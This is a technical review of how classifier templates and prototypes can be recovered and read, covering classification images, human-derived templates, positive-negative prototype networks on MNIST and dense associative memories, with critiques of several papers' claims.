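Classification images are an older way to estimate an observer's template, and they do not require a trained classifier. The observer sees one of two pictures, A or B, under random noise and says which it was. Sometimes the noise happens to make A look like B. If $\bar{n}_{XY}$ is the average noise on trials where the picture was $X$ and the answer was $Y$, the classification image is

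$$c = (\bar{n}_{AA} + \bar{n}_{BA}) - (\bar{n}_{AB} + \bar{n}_{BB}).$$

It is positive where brighter noise made the observer more likely to answer A.

To see why this works, suppose the observer answers A whenever the dot product of a template $t$ with the noisy picture exceeds some threshold, and that the noise is white, meaning independent from pixel to pixel and equally strong everywhere. Any noise pattern is the sum of a part along $t$ and a part at right angles to it. Only the part along $t$ affects the answer, so the other part averages out over many trials and $c$ points along $t$.

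With correlated noise, the result is proportional to $\Sigma t$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise, so it is an activation pattern instead of a filter. *Structure from Noise* (2025), a study of software that picks out particles in microscope images, confirmed both cases by simulation. When the researchers used templates to select samples of pure white noise, the averages of the selected samples looked like the templates. With correlated noise, the averages looked like the templates multiplied by the covariance. Microscopists can therefore see a particle in the average when there was none in the data.

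The method needs many trials. For a linear observer who makes no random errors and gives both answers equally often, the correlation between the classification image and the true template is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \pi d / 2N}},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels and $N$ the number of trials. With 256 × 256 pixels, 10,000 trials give a correlation of only 0.30, and a million trials give 0.95. Researchers therefore often build the noise from fewer components than there are pixels.

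Song, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, added noise made of 4,092 waves to a gender-neutral face. Sixteen people each judged the gender of 1,000 noisy faces, and two neural networks also judged such faces. The classification image of VGG-Face, a network first trained to recognise individuals, correlated with the human one at 0.73. Agreement was much stronger for broad shading (0.87 at 2 cycles per image) than for fine detail (0.11 at 32 cycles). For AlexNet, first trained to recognise objects, the correlation was −0.04, although it classified the gender of ordinary photographs with 89.3% accuracy.

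Song and colleagues conclude that AlexNet relies on completely different information from people, but another of their results makes this less certain. When they used AlexNet's classification image as a template for real faces, it separated men from women only weakly, and in the wrong direction. So the image cannot be a good summary of how AlexNet classifies real faces. A classification image is a linear approximation around the pictures used in the experiment, and a deep network may behave quite differently on other pictures.

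A classification image's resemblance to its class is a poor guide to how accurately it classifies. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, fed white noise to classifiers trained on MNIST and averaged the noise assigned to each digit. The averages from a convolutional network mostly looked like digits, while those from logistic regression did not. But when used as templates to classify real digits, the convolutional network's averages were right 25.8% of the time and logistic regression's were right 47.6% of the time.

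People may also use several templates per class, and a single average would blend them like the two-headed horse. In *Visual noise reveals category representations*, Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin tested this by showing people a faint white square in one of four places and asking whether it was in the top or bottom half. An observer with a single "top" template would give the two top places equal weight, while one with a separate template for each place would give more weight to the place where the square was. Four people gave that place about 2.5 times as much weight as the other place in the same half. On the 135 trials where the two models' predictions differed strongly, people's answers fitted the model with several templates 113 times.

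### Classifiers from human imagination

In *Learning visual biases from human imagination* (2014), Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues showed people noise with no picture underneath. White noise in pixel space almost never looks like an object, so they sampled 150,000 random points in a feature space and used an algorithm to convert each point into an image. Online workers then said whether they saw, for example, a car. The template was the average feature vector of the images they labelled "car" minus the average of the rest. Workers were paid 10 cents per 100 images, so one judgement of every image cost about $150.

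The templates were blurry but recognisable when drawn as pictures. The car template had a vehicle-like shape on a dark road, and the fire hydrant template was red with two arms. For sports balls, the template from workers in India showed a red ball, while the one from workers in the United States showed an orange or brown ball. Vondrick and colleagues suspect that this reflects the popularity of cricket in India and of basketball and American football in the United States.

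They then used the templates as class weights on real photographs. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs of the object above other photographs; 100 is perfect. In the combined version, they trained a support vector machine on one or five photographs of the object and many of other things, and required its weight vector to stay within 30° of the human template.

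| Classifier | Car | Person | Fire hydrant | Bottle | Television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 7.3 | 32.3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Template alone | 27.5 | 65.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 23.8 |
| 1 photo | 11.6 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 11.2 | 38.6 |
| 1 photo + template | 29.0 | 69.3 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 43.1 |
| 5 photos | 37.8 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 38.1 | 66.7 |
| 5 photos + template | 43.5 | 73.7 | 50.1 | 38.7 | 68.8 |

The person template did better than a classifier trained on one photograph of a person, but the bottle template, which wrongly favoured blue objects, was barely above chance. When classifiers were trained on five photographs, the templates added little except for cars and people.

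The templates depend on labelled data as well as imagination, because the feature space came from a network trained on ImageNet. Vondrick and colleagues point out that this network had not learned fire hydrants as a class, and that hand-designed features also gave useful templates. With the hand-designed features, televisions scored 27.0 and bottles 15.9, but fire hydrants only 0.8.

### Prototypes and typicality in feature space

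Psychologists have long debated whether people store an average for each category (a prototype) or many individual examples (exemplars). *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compared the two theories on 511,400 human judgements of CIFAR-10 photographs. The choice of feature space mattered most, and features from trained classifiers predicted people's answers far better than hand-designed ones. In every feature space, the best model was a type of prototype model.

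As in the face experiments, plain class means did poorly here, worse than the network's own output probabilities. The apparent contradiction comes from the successful prototype models, which had extra parameters fitted to people's answers. One of them lets the weights and biases of the class-mean rule vary freely, which makes it an ordinary linear classifier, as the first section explained.

Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, instead asked how typical an image is of its category. They reanalysed an experiment in which 30 to 33 people per category looked at five images and picked the most and the least typical. For 785 categories, they compared three models (prototype, exemplar and linear decision boundary) in the feature spaces of five modern networks. A prototype model gives its highest score to an image at the category's average. A linear score keeps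 rising with distance from the boundary, so it can favour an extreme example over a typical one.

The class-mean prototype model with features from an ImageNet classifier did best, though its lead over its rivals was not consistently significant. It predicted both choices correctly 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and 32.75% for predictions based on the other participants' answers. The decision-boundary models were clearly better at assigning images to categories, but this did not make them better at predicting typicality. The experiment had only one set of five images per category. Inbar and Golan recommend collecting more extensive data, because simulations showed that all 15 combinations made distinct predictions.

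## Handwritten digits: a class weight as the difference of two prototypes

Every nearest-prototype classifier can be rewritten as a linear one, as the first section showed. Recovering prototypes from trained class weights would do the reverse, and would give people something easier to look at than a weight image. Zarei Sabzevar, Ghiasi-Shirazi and Harati tried this on 28×28-pixel MNIST digits in *Prototype-based interpretation of the functionality of neurons in winner-take-all neural networks* (2020). They found that one prototype per weight vector was not enough, and wrote each weight vector as the difference of two prototypes.

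### From weights to centres

The classifiers have six units for each digit, 60 in all. Each unit has its own weight vector $w_j$ and bias $b_j$, and the classifier outputs the digit of the highest-scoring unit. This design, a winner-take-all network, can store separate templates for a 7 with a crossbar and a 7 without one.

The distance version stores a centre $c_j$ for each unit and picks the unit with the smallest value of $\|x - c_j\|^2 + d_j^2$. The bias $d_j$ works like an extra pixel that is always 0 in the input and $d_j$ in the centre, so a large $d_j$ makes a unit less likely to be picked, whatever the input.

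To convert linear scores into distances, choose a positive number $\alpha$ and a vector $u$, both the same for all units, and set $c_j = \alpha w_j + u$. Multiplying out gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - c_j\|^2 + d_j^2\right) = \alpha\, w_j \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|c_j\|^2 + d_j^2\right) + \left(u \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2\right).$$

The last bracket is the same for every unit, so it doesn't affect which unit comes first. The two networks agree on every input if the middle term equals $\alpha b_j$ minus some constant $\gamma$, which means

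$$d_j^2 = 2\gamma - 2\alpha b_j - \|c_j\|^2.$$

A large enough $\gamma$ keeps all the $d_j^2$ from being negative, so the conversion always works.

This construction allows any $\alpha$ and any $u$, so it does not determine what the centres look like. With a tiny $\alpha$ and a portrait of a face as $u$, all 60 centres would look like that face, and the network would still classify digits exactly as before. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues therefore chose the $\alpha$ and $u$ that bring the centres as close as possible to the training images they win. The resulting centres looked slightly more like digits than the weights did, but much less like digits than the averages of groups of similar digits.

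These centres still needed the extra biases, without which accuracy fell from 96.51% to 89.12%. Training the centres further raised accuracy to 96.70% but made them even less readable.

### Why training spoils the centres

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), the older prototype method, has the same problem. In its first version, LVQ1, each training image moves the nearest prototype closer if their labels match and away if they don't. A later version, LVQ2.1, concentrates on images near the boundary between two classes, moving the nearest prototype of the right class closer and the nearest one of the wrong class away. On MNIST, LVQ1 gave readable prototypes. LVQ2.1 was more accurate, but its prototypes were unreadable and had some negative pixel values.

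The negative pixels are not what makes such methods accurate. Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a version of LVQ that minimises

$$\frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-},$$

where $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the squared distances from an image to the nearest prototype of the right class and of a wrong class. Keeping all pixels within the normal brightness range cost less than 1% in accuracy. (That rules out impossible brightness values, though a picture with legal pixel values can still be static.) The number of prototypes mattered far more. Accuracy was 83% with one prototype per digit and 95% with 128.

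Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained their distance network with a softmax, which turns the units' scores into probabilities. Each training image $x$ then changes every centre by the rule

$$c_j \leftarrow c_j + \mu\beta\,(\tau_j - y_j)(x - c_j).$$

Here $\mu$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ is a learned number that scales the scores, and $y_j$ is the probability the network gives to unit $j$. The target $\tau_j$ is zero for units of the wrong digits. The targets for units of the right digit are proportional to their current probabilities and add up to one. Each of these targets is at least as large as $y_j$, so the centres of those units move towards the image. All other centres move away from it, by an amount proportional to $y_j$.

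A centre for the digit 9 is therefore a sum of 9s minus a sum of other digits, mainly those the network confuses with a 9. The subtraction improves accuracy, but the centre no longer looks like a clear 9 when viewed as an image.

### Two prototypes per unit

The remedy is to store the two sums separately. Each unit has a positive prototype $c^+$ and a negative prototype $c^-$, and its score is high when the input is closer to the positive one:

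$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x - c^+\|^2 - \|x - c^-\|^2\right).$$

Multiplying out both distances gives

$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|x\|^2 - 2c^+ \cdot x + \|c^+\|^2 - \|x\|^2 + 2c^- \cdot x - \|c^-\|^2\right).$$

The two $\|x\|^2$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$z = (c^+ - c^-) \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|c^+\|^2 - \|c^-\|^2\right).$$

This is an ordinary linear score with weight vector $w = c^+ - c^-$. The paper prints the bias with the opposite sign, both in this formula and the training algorithm.

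A two-pixel example shows the effect of the sign. Suppose a unit has to tell 9s from 4s. The first pixel is on the vertical stroke that both digits have, and the second is on the bar that closes the top of a 9. Let the prototypes be $c^+ = (0.9, 0.7)$ and $c^- = (0.9, 0.3)$, with 1 for full ink. Then

$$w = (0, 0.4), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}(1.30 - 0.90) = -0.2.$$

The input $(0.8, 0.6)$ has a squared distance of 0.02 from $c^+$ and 0.10 from $c^-$, so its score is half the difference, 0.04. The linear formula gives the same result, $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.04$. An input identical to the negative prototype should score below zero, and it does, at $0.12 - 0.2 = -0.08$. With the printed sign on the constant 0.2, it would score $+0.32$.

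Both prototypes contain the vertical stroke, but the stroke's weight is exactly zero. The prototypes show most of a digit, while the weight image shows only the bar that distinguishes the two digits. The input $(0, 0.6)$, which has no vertical stroke, also scores 0.04.

We can make the role of the shared part explicit with the midpoint $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(c^+ + c^-)$. The score is then

$$z = (c^+ - c^-) \cdot (x - m).$$

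The midpoint $m$ affects the score only through $(c^+ - c^-) \cdot m$, which sets the bias. So any linear unit can have readable prototypes without further training. If $m$ is any picture for which the unit's score is zero, adding half the weight vector to it gives $c^+$, and subtracting half gives $c^-$. If we first scale down the weights of all units by the same factor, both prototypes will look like $m$, whatever $m$ shows. We can therefore learn about the training data from readable prototypes only if the training procedure ties them to the data.

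### Training by attraction only

The procedure that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues designed does tie them to the data. For each training image, it updates the positive prototypes of the right digit and the negative prototypes of all other digits:

$$c_j^+ \leftarrow c_j^+ + \mu\beta\,(\tau_j - y_j)(x - c_j^+) \quad \text{(right digit)},$$

$$c_j^- \leftarrow c_j^- + \mu\beta\, y_j\,(x - c_j^-) \quad \text{(other digits)}.$$

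Ordinary gradient descent would also push the right digit's negative prototypes and the other digits' positive prototypes away from the image. The researchers left out these two updates, so each prototype only moves towards real images and ends up close to a weighted average of them.

That average gives more weight to images on which the network makes larger errors. Suppose $\mu\beta$ is 0.1, and a unit for 9 outputs a probability of 0.3 when the image shows a 4. The unit's negative prototype moves 3% of the way towards that 4. If the unit outputs a probability of 0.001 for an image of a 1, the prototype moves only 0.01% of the way towards that 1. Positive prototypes also depend mostly on difficult cases, because an image that the network recognises with near certainty hardly moves them. The support vector machine's faces in the previous section were androgynous for a similar reason.

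This explains how two averages of training images can produce a filter. In the lamp example, a classifier that uses only the lamp pixel makes errors when the lamp is on in weak daylight or off in strong daylight. Suppose the positive prototype averages "on" pictures whose daylight is 0.5 below normal, and the negative prototype averages "off" pictures whose daylight is 0.5 above normal. Then $c^+ = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $c^- = (-0.5, 0.5)$. Their difference is $(1, -1)$, the weights that cancel the daylight. The difference between the plain class means would be $(2, 0)$.

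### What the digits looked like

The positive prototypes looked like digits, and the network was the most accurate of those tested on the 10,000 MNIST test images:

| Classifier, six units per digit | Accuracy | Appearance of the stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| LVQ1 | 90.78% | Digits |
| LVQ3 | 91.04% | Not typical of the digits |
| LVQ2.1 | 94.04% | Not typical of the digits |
| Linear scores | 96.51% | Pixel votes for and against |
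| One centre per unit | 96.70% | Worse than the converted weights |
| Two prototypes per unit | 96.95% | Digits |

At its best, the new network classified 44 more images correctly than the linear network. Part of that gain may come from starting its prototypes as averages of similar digits. From a random start, it reached 96.81%. The linear network can represent every decision rule that the new one can, because both compute linear scores in the end. More importantly, the readable prototypes didn't reduce accuracy.

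Surprisingly, a negative prototype for 9 looked just like the positive one to the researchers, even though it contains no 9s except through its starting point. They explain that its updates use images mistaken for a 9, which are the ones that look most like a 9. The difference between the two prototypes looked much like the linear network's weight image.

But the negative prototypes' starting values may be part of the explanation. Each began as a copy of the positive prototype with a little random noise added. The learning rate halved after every pass through the training images, so the rates for all 200 passes add up to only about twice the first rate. If that first rate was low, the negative prototypes may have kept much of their original appearance. Starting them from random values would test this, but the researchers report only the accuracy for that case.

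In *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (2025), Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati report that the earlier model's negative prototypes for male and female faces somewhat resembled the opposite gender. This gives some support to the idea that negative prototypes come from the other class, though with only two classes they have no other source.

The prototypes give a good idea of what the digits look like, but they don't show well how the network distinguishes them. To see that, a viewer needs the difference between two prototypes that look almost the same. Readable averages are also easy to get from MNIST, because its digits are small, centred and on a black background. Only the researchers judged whether the prototypes were readable.

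### Rejecting faces and adversarial images

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also used the positive prototypes to detect images that are not digits. They showed the trained network 400 photographs of faces, shrunk to MNIST size. The ordinary softmax often assigned a face to some digit with more than 99% probability. The researchers then computed a second probability for the predicted digit $k$, from the positive prototypes alone:

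$$P^+ = \frac{\sum_{j \in k} e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\|x - c_j^+\|^2}}{\sum_{\text{all } j} e^{-\frac{\beta}{2}\|x - c_j^+\|^2}}.$$

Rejecting every image with $P^+$ below 0.19 removed 98.75% of the faces and kept 96.70% of the digits. The best threshold on the ordinary probability removed 64.50% of the faces and kept 77.95% of the digits.

The researchers are wrong to attribute this to the large distance between a non-digit image and every positive prototype. The term $\|x\|^2$ appears in every exponent and cancels in the fraction, so $P^+$ depends only on which prototypes are closer than others. For example, the corners of MNIST images are always black, so painting them white would increase the distance to every positive prototype by the same amount and leave these probabilities unchanged.

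$P^+$ tests whether a linear classifier with weights $c^+ - c^-$ agrees with one with weights $c^+$. They usually agree on digits and disagree on faces. A threshold on the distance itself would use the fixed minimum that makes prototypes attractive for spotting outliers. Faces are also an easy test because they fill the frame with grey.

The second test used adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The researchers made 90,000 of them by altering each test digit in nine ways, so that the network classified it as each of the other digits, and 10,000 more by starting from noise. A threshold of 0.3 on $P^+$ rejected 90.39% of these images and kept 91.34% of the real digits. No threshold on the ordinary probability could reject even 1% of the adversarial images.

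This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers optimised the images against only the ordinary score. An attacker who knew about the second check could optimise against both, since $P^+$ is just as easy to differentiate.

Saralajew and colleagues tested their prototype classifiers against adversarial attacks. When the change to an image could have a length of at most 1.5 (with pixels from 0 to 1), LVQ with 128 prototypes per digit classified 68% of the test images correctly, compared with 50% for a convolutional network. When every pixel could change by up to 0.3, LVQ's accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 93% for a network with adversarial training. The images that fooled LVQ often looked like blends of two digits, so at least some of its errors would make sense to a person.

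### Prototypes for harder images

Later work on photographs mostly moved the prototypes into feature space. Zarei-Sabzevar and Harati trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, so that each class weight was also the centre of its class. Instead of storing negative prototypes, they used the nearest prototype of another class. This is possible because the network can rearrange features around the prototypes, which it can't do with pixels. Accuracy rose from 93.81% with ordinary training to 95.40% on CIFAR-10, and from 92.16% to 95.18% on 102 kinds of flowers. But each prototype is a list of 512 features instead of a picture.

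*Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Sharma, Xian and colleagues, 2023) also trained prototypes in feature space, for collections with up to 8,142 species. Training moved the prototypes towards images of their own class and away from images of other classes, and they ended up further apart than the class means. Pushing prototypes away from other classes distorted the digit pictures, but it is therefore useful in feature space too, where the prototypes are not pictures.

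Another approach is to store each prototype as an image and pass it through the network, so that the comparison happens in feature space but people can still look at the prototype. Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning did this for two networks trained on MNIST in *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025). One had an ordinary linear readout. The other used a similarity measure from psychology, which adds up the features that two objects share and subtracts those that only one has. The linear network was slightly more accurate (99.1% compared with 98.7%), but its prototypes looked like texture, while the other network's had recognisable pen strokes. The second network's 7 had both a serif and a crossbar, as if it combined several ways of writing the digit.

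The similarity measure may not be the only cause of this difference. The linear network had two additional layers between the convolutional features and its readout, so its stored images passed through more of the network. Doumbouya and colleagues themselves also judged the pictures.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, took the same approach to photographs. They started with one random training image per class and adjusted its pixels, keeping the feature network fixed. This reached 79.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.40% on ten easy ImageNet classes, compared with 78.97% and 73.20% for a linear readout on the same features. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate than the linear readout, at 97.82% against 98.24%. Storing prototypes as images therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, at least with small networks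 like these.

The images may be misleading. A prototype that starts as a photograph of a ship may still look like that photograph after training, even if small changes to its pixels have moved it far in feature space. García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu raise this problem in the subtitle of *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* by asking whether a 1 can look like a 0.

Khan and colleagues found evidence of this danger in their measurements. On CIFAR-10, changes with an average length of 0.194 were enough to make the prototype classifier misclassify images. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is less than one brightness level out of 255 per value. To try to prevent this, they penalised the network whenever slightly noisy copies of an image moved too far in feature space. The penalty nearly doubled the average length needed on MNIST, from 1.57 to 2.93, but left it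 unchanged on CIFAR-10. They conclude that their classifiers for photographs are not yet robust enough to be truly interpretable.

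## Handwritten digits: from shared features to whole-digit prototypes

The researchers in the previous section decided in advance whether their digit classifiers would store weights or prototypes. In *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, Krotov and Hopfield (2016) built a network in which one number, $n$, largely determines which of these it learns. As $n$ goes from small to large, training produces whole digits instead of fragments that several digits share, while the error rate hardly changes.

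### An energy function and the equivalent network

An associative memory is a network that stores patterns and completes a partial one. Krotov and Hopfield treat an image and its label as a single pattern, so classifying an image means filling in the missing label. The state $\sigma$ of the network consists of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, scaled from −1 to 1, and ten label units. Each memory $\xi^\mu$ is a vector of the same length. The energy of a state is

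$$E = -\sum_{\mu} F(\xi^\mu \cdot \sigma), \qquad F(x) = \begin{cases} x^n & x \ge 0 \\ 0 & x < 0. \end{cases}$$

The energy is low when the state has a large dot product, or overlap, with at least one memory. With $n = 2$ and no cut-off at zero, this is the classical Hopfield network of 1982, which can reliably store only about 0.14 random patterns per unit, or about 110 with 784 units. With a general power $n$, the limit grows roughly as the number of units to the power $n - 1$, which was the original reason for trying larger powers.

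To classify an image, the network keeps the pixels fixed and compares the energy with each label unit off and on. Let $a_\mu$ be the overlap between the image and the pixel part of memory $\mu$, and let $\xi^\mu_k$ be the memory's entry for digit $k$. If the label units stay close to zero, switching unit $k$ from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ lowers the energy by

$$\sum_\mu \left[F(a_\mu + \varepsilon\,\xi^\mu_k) - F(a_\mu - \varepsilon\,\xi^\mu_k)\right] \approx 2\varepsilon \sum_\mu \xi^\mu_k\, F'(a_\mu).$$

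The score of digit $k$ is therefore $\sum_\mu \xi^\mu_k f(a_\mu)$ with $f = F'$. This formula describes an ordinary network with one hidden layer. The pixel part of each memory holds the weights into one hidden unit, $f$ is the unit's activation function, and the label part holds the weights out of it. For $n = 2$, $f$ is (up to a factor of 2) the rectified linear unit, then the most common activation function, which replaces negative sums with zero. For $n = 3$, $f$ is a rectified parabola.

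We can draw the pixel part of a memory in the same way as a weight image. But the model does not assign any of these pictures to a single class, because all ten digits share the memories, and each memory can count towards some digits and against others.

### Why a large power favours whole digits

Suppose one memory has an overlap of 100 with an image and counts towards 4, while ten other memories each have an overlap of 80 and count towards 9. A memory's influence is proportional to its overlap to the power $n - 1$, so the ten together have $10 \times 0.8^{\,n-1}$ times the influence of the first. If we split the first memory into two, each with half its pixels and an overlap of 50, the halves together have $2 \times 0.5^{\,n-1}$ times the influence of the whole.

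| $n$ | Ten memories with overlap 80 | Two halves with overlap 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.000004 |
| 30 | 0.015 | 0.000000004 |

The network answers 9 when $n$ is 2 or 3, because the ten weaker memories together outweigh the best match. It answers 4 when $n$ is 20 or 30, because the best match then outweighs the rest. The last column shows why the best match has to contain the whole digit at these higher values of $n$. At $n = 2$, splitting a digit between memories loses nothing, so training can store a stroke once and use it for every digit that has it. At $n = 30$, a memory containing only half a digit contributes almost nothing, and larger weights can't make up the difference because Krotov and Hopfield kept every weight between −1 and 1.

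### Two thousand memories at four powers

Krotov and Hopfield trained networks with 2,000 memories on MNIST, starting from random values, and displayed 25 randomly chosen memories for each of four powers. The error rates below come from their follow-up, *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017), which used networks of the same design.

| $n$ | What the memories look like | Test error |
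|---|---|---|
| 2 | Not digits; patterns that could help with several digits | 1.51% |
| 3 | Much the same as for $n = 2$ | 1.44% |
| 20 | Many recognisable digits with blank margins | 1.61% |
| 30 | Mostly whole digits or large parts of them, with a few features | 1.80% |

The weights in the margins at $n = 20$ are close to zero. People write with strokes of different thickness, and whether a pixel near the edge of a stroke has ink makes almost no difference to the energy.

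None of the memories shown from the most accurate network were recognisable digits. The network with $n = 30$ had more readable memories than the one with $n = 2$ but made 29 more errors on 10,000 test images, which is a small loss of accuracy if someone wants to read the memories.

However, the networks differed in more than $n$. Krotov and Hopfield also tuned a temperature, which rescales the overlaps, and the exponent of the training loss. They raised the error to a power between 4 and 8 for small $n$, and to a power of about 60 for $n = 20$ and $30$. The higher power makes training concentrate on the largest errors. These settings could explain some of the change in the pictures.

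### Measuring the transition

Krotov and Hopfield also measured the change in two ways that don't require looking at pictures. They first counted how many digits each memory votes for, meaning how many of its ten label entries are positive. At small $n$, most memories vote for three to five digits, but at $n = 30$, more than 40% vote for only one.

For each test image, they then counted the memories that contribute more than 90% as much to the decision as the largest contributor. There are often many when $n$ is small, but at $n = 30$, more than 8,000 of the 10,000 test images have only one.

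The second measure would change with $n$ even if the memories stayed the same. At $n = 2$, a memory passes the cut-off if its overlap is at least 90% of the largest one. At $n = 30$, its overlap must be at least 99.6% of the largest, because $0.996^{29}$ is about 0.9. The measure is therefore good evidence about how the network decides, but weak evidence about what its memories contain. The vote count depends on what the network has learned, but it measures how specialised the memories are, not how closely they resemble digits. For example, each class weight of an ordinary linear classifier belongs to exactly one class, but can still look like static when displayed as an image.

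Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, found a more direct measure. Each training step adds multiples of training images to a memory, so they wrote every memory as a weighted sum of training images:

$$\xi^\mu = \sum_i \alpha_i^\mu\, x_i.$$

They used 100 memories and only 200 training digits, 20 of each kind. With fewer images than pixels, the coefficients are normally unique. The researchers then recorded the largest coefficient in each memory and the number of images needed to rebuild it closely. In these comparisons they changed only $n$ and the temperature. (Their $n$ is the power of the activation function, so it is one less than Krotov and Hopfield's.)

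At small $n$, each memory was a sum of many different digits with small positive and negative coefficients. Above a threshold in $n$, the largest coefficient rose sharply, and eventually a few images of one digit were enough to rebuild a memory. This supports the claim that the power $n$ itself drives the transition. But temperature also mattered, since at high temperatures and intermediate $n$, rebuilding a memory still took 50 to 100 images.

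These prototypes may be closer to copies of single training images than those in the original experiment. Boukacem and colleagues had two training images per memory, while Krotov and Hopfield had 30 and report that their prototypes are not simply copies.

A reduced version with two memories and two training images helps explain where pure prototypes come from. When both images showed the same digit, each memory could end up as one image with no trace of the other. A small contribution from the other image always remained when the digits differed. Competition between memories for the same digit therefore seems to make them pure, while telling digits apart leaves some contrast in the memories.

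At a power of 30, all the memories first came to resemble a 1 and then split into groups, with 0 and 2 among the last digits to appear. Memories can also look like digits that the network has never seen. When Boukacem and colleagues trained a network on only 1s, 4s and 7s, its memories looked like an 8 before the first split and like a 9 before the second. These apparent 8s and 9s were mixtures of the training digits. Such mixtures can survive to the end of training if the temperature is too high, because some memories then never split.

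### The training objective matters too

Digit-like memories can also form at a small power. *Unsupervised prototype learning in an associative-memory network* (2017) trained a Hopfield network with a power of 2 on MNIST without labels, and its 500 memories included recognisable digits. With labels, the transition to whole-digit prototypes had come at a power of about 20. The paper suggests that the training objectives may explain the difference. A network that has to model the images must capture what the digits have in common, which a network trained only to predict labels can ignore.

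The same explanation fits a newer model. Thériault and Tantari (2025), in *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory*, replaced the power with an exponential, so that the score of class $k$ is approximately

$$\sum_\mu p_k^\mu\, e^{\beta\, w^\mu \cdot x}.$$

Here $w^\mu$ is a memory, $p_k^\mu$ is the strength of its link to class $k$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the best match dominates. Images and memories all have length one. The loss is lower when the model gives high probability to the image and its label together, not just to the label. Their equations imply that each memory at the end of training is a weighted average of training images, with no negative weights, rescaled to length one. This rules out the subtraction that makes filters hard to read, much as training only by attraction did for the paired prototypes.

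With 1,000 memories and $\beta = 18$, the model classified 91% of MNIST digits correctly, but many memories remained noise, and these contributed nothing. In Krotov and Hopfield's network at small $n$, by contrast, a picture that looks meaningless can be a useful feature. Lowering $\beta$ to 6 removed the noise, but the memories became blurrier and less varied, and accuracy fell to 79%. Thériault and Tantari then changed the loss so that $\beta$ could grow slowly during training, which gave clean memories and 96% accuracy. They also sped up training by starting with few memories and repeatedly splitting them, following the pattern Boukacem and colleagues had observed.

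The model gave about 98% of test digits the label of the memory they most resembled. A person who finds the closest memory can therefore usually predict the model's answer from one picture, which is impossible when hundreds of features contribute. But the figure was about 99% for digits the model classified correctly and only about 70% for those it got wrong, so the nearest memory is less reliable for explaining mistakes.

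Changing the activation function can also move a network the other way, from whole images to shared parts. In *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity*, Shafiei Kafraj, Krotov and Latham (2026) used a threshold, so that every hidden unit with a large enough overlap switches on fully. They trained the network to rebuild each image by adding up the pictures of the active units. Fifty units were enough to store 60,000 MNIST digits, nearly all of them as distinct patterns. With the same number of units, earlier versions in which only one unit ends up active could store at most 50 images. A separate classifier, given only the hidden units' patterns, labelled 95% of test digits correctly.

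So a memory that looks like a digit may reflect the activation function or the loss as well as what the network has learned about digits, and an accurate classifier may contain memories that look like no digit. Anyone comparing the pictures from two networks needs to know how both were built before concluding that one has learned the digits better.

### Images made from the memories

The power $n$ also changes the class images. In their follow-up, Krotov and Hopfield started from noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the network classified the image as a chosen digit. With $n = 2$ or $3$ the results were speckle, and with $n = 20$ or $30$ they were plausible handwritten digits.

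The formula for the score explains most of this. The direction in which the score of digit $k$ rises fastest is

$$\sum_\mu \xi^\mu_k\, f'(a_\mu)\, \xi^\mu,$$

where the last $\xi^\mu$ is the memory's pixel part. At $n = 2$, $f'$ is the same for every memory with a positive overlap, so each step adds a mixture of all of these. At $n = 30$, each step mostly adds the best-matching memory, which looks like a digit.

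Krotov and Hopfield also altered test digits until the network was undecided between two answers. At small $n$, adding a little speckle was enough, while at $n = 30$ the altered image looked like a blend of two digits. The $n = 30$ network correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the networks with small $n$. Images made to fool the $n = 30$ network did fool it, but a person might also find many of them ambiguous.

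### Thin evidence on photographs

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between powers on photographs, and there is reason to doubt that it would give equally clear pictures. All these networks compare images pixel by pixel, which works for MNIST because two 6s overlap heavily. When Shafiei Kafraj and colleagues stored CIFAR-10 photographs in a network with 500 hidden units, a classifier using the hidden patterns reached 40% accuracy, compared with 88% for a convolutional network on the original photographs. They explain that two photographs of dogs, for example, need not have similar pixels.

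Cowsik and Sriram (2026), in *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, studied prototypes that form without training. They reduced pictures of clothes and shoes to pure black and white and stored them as memories. They started the network at an ankle boot and let it move to a state of lower energy. At a large power it stayed at that boot. At smaller powers it moved to a generic boot, then to a generic shoe, and finally to a blank picture. Here a smaller power gives more general prototypes because the memories are fixed and more of them influence the state at once. On more complicated collections of images, the prototypes became washed out and blurry.

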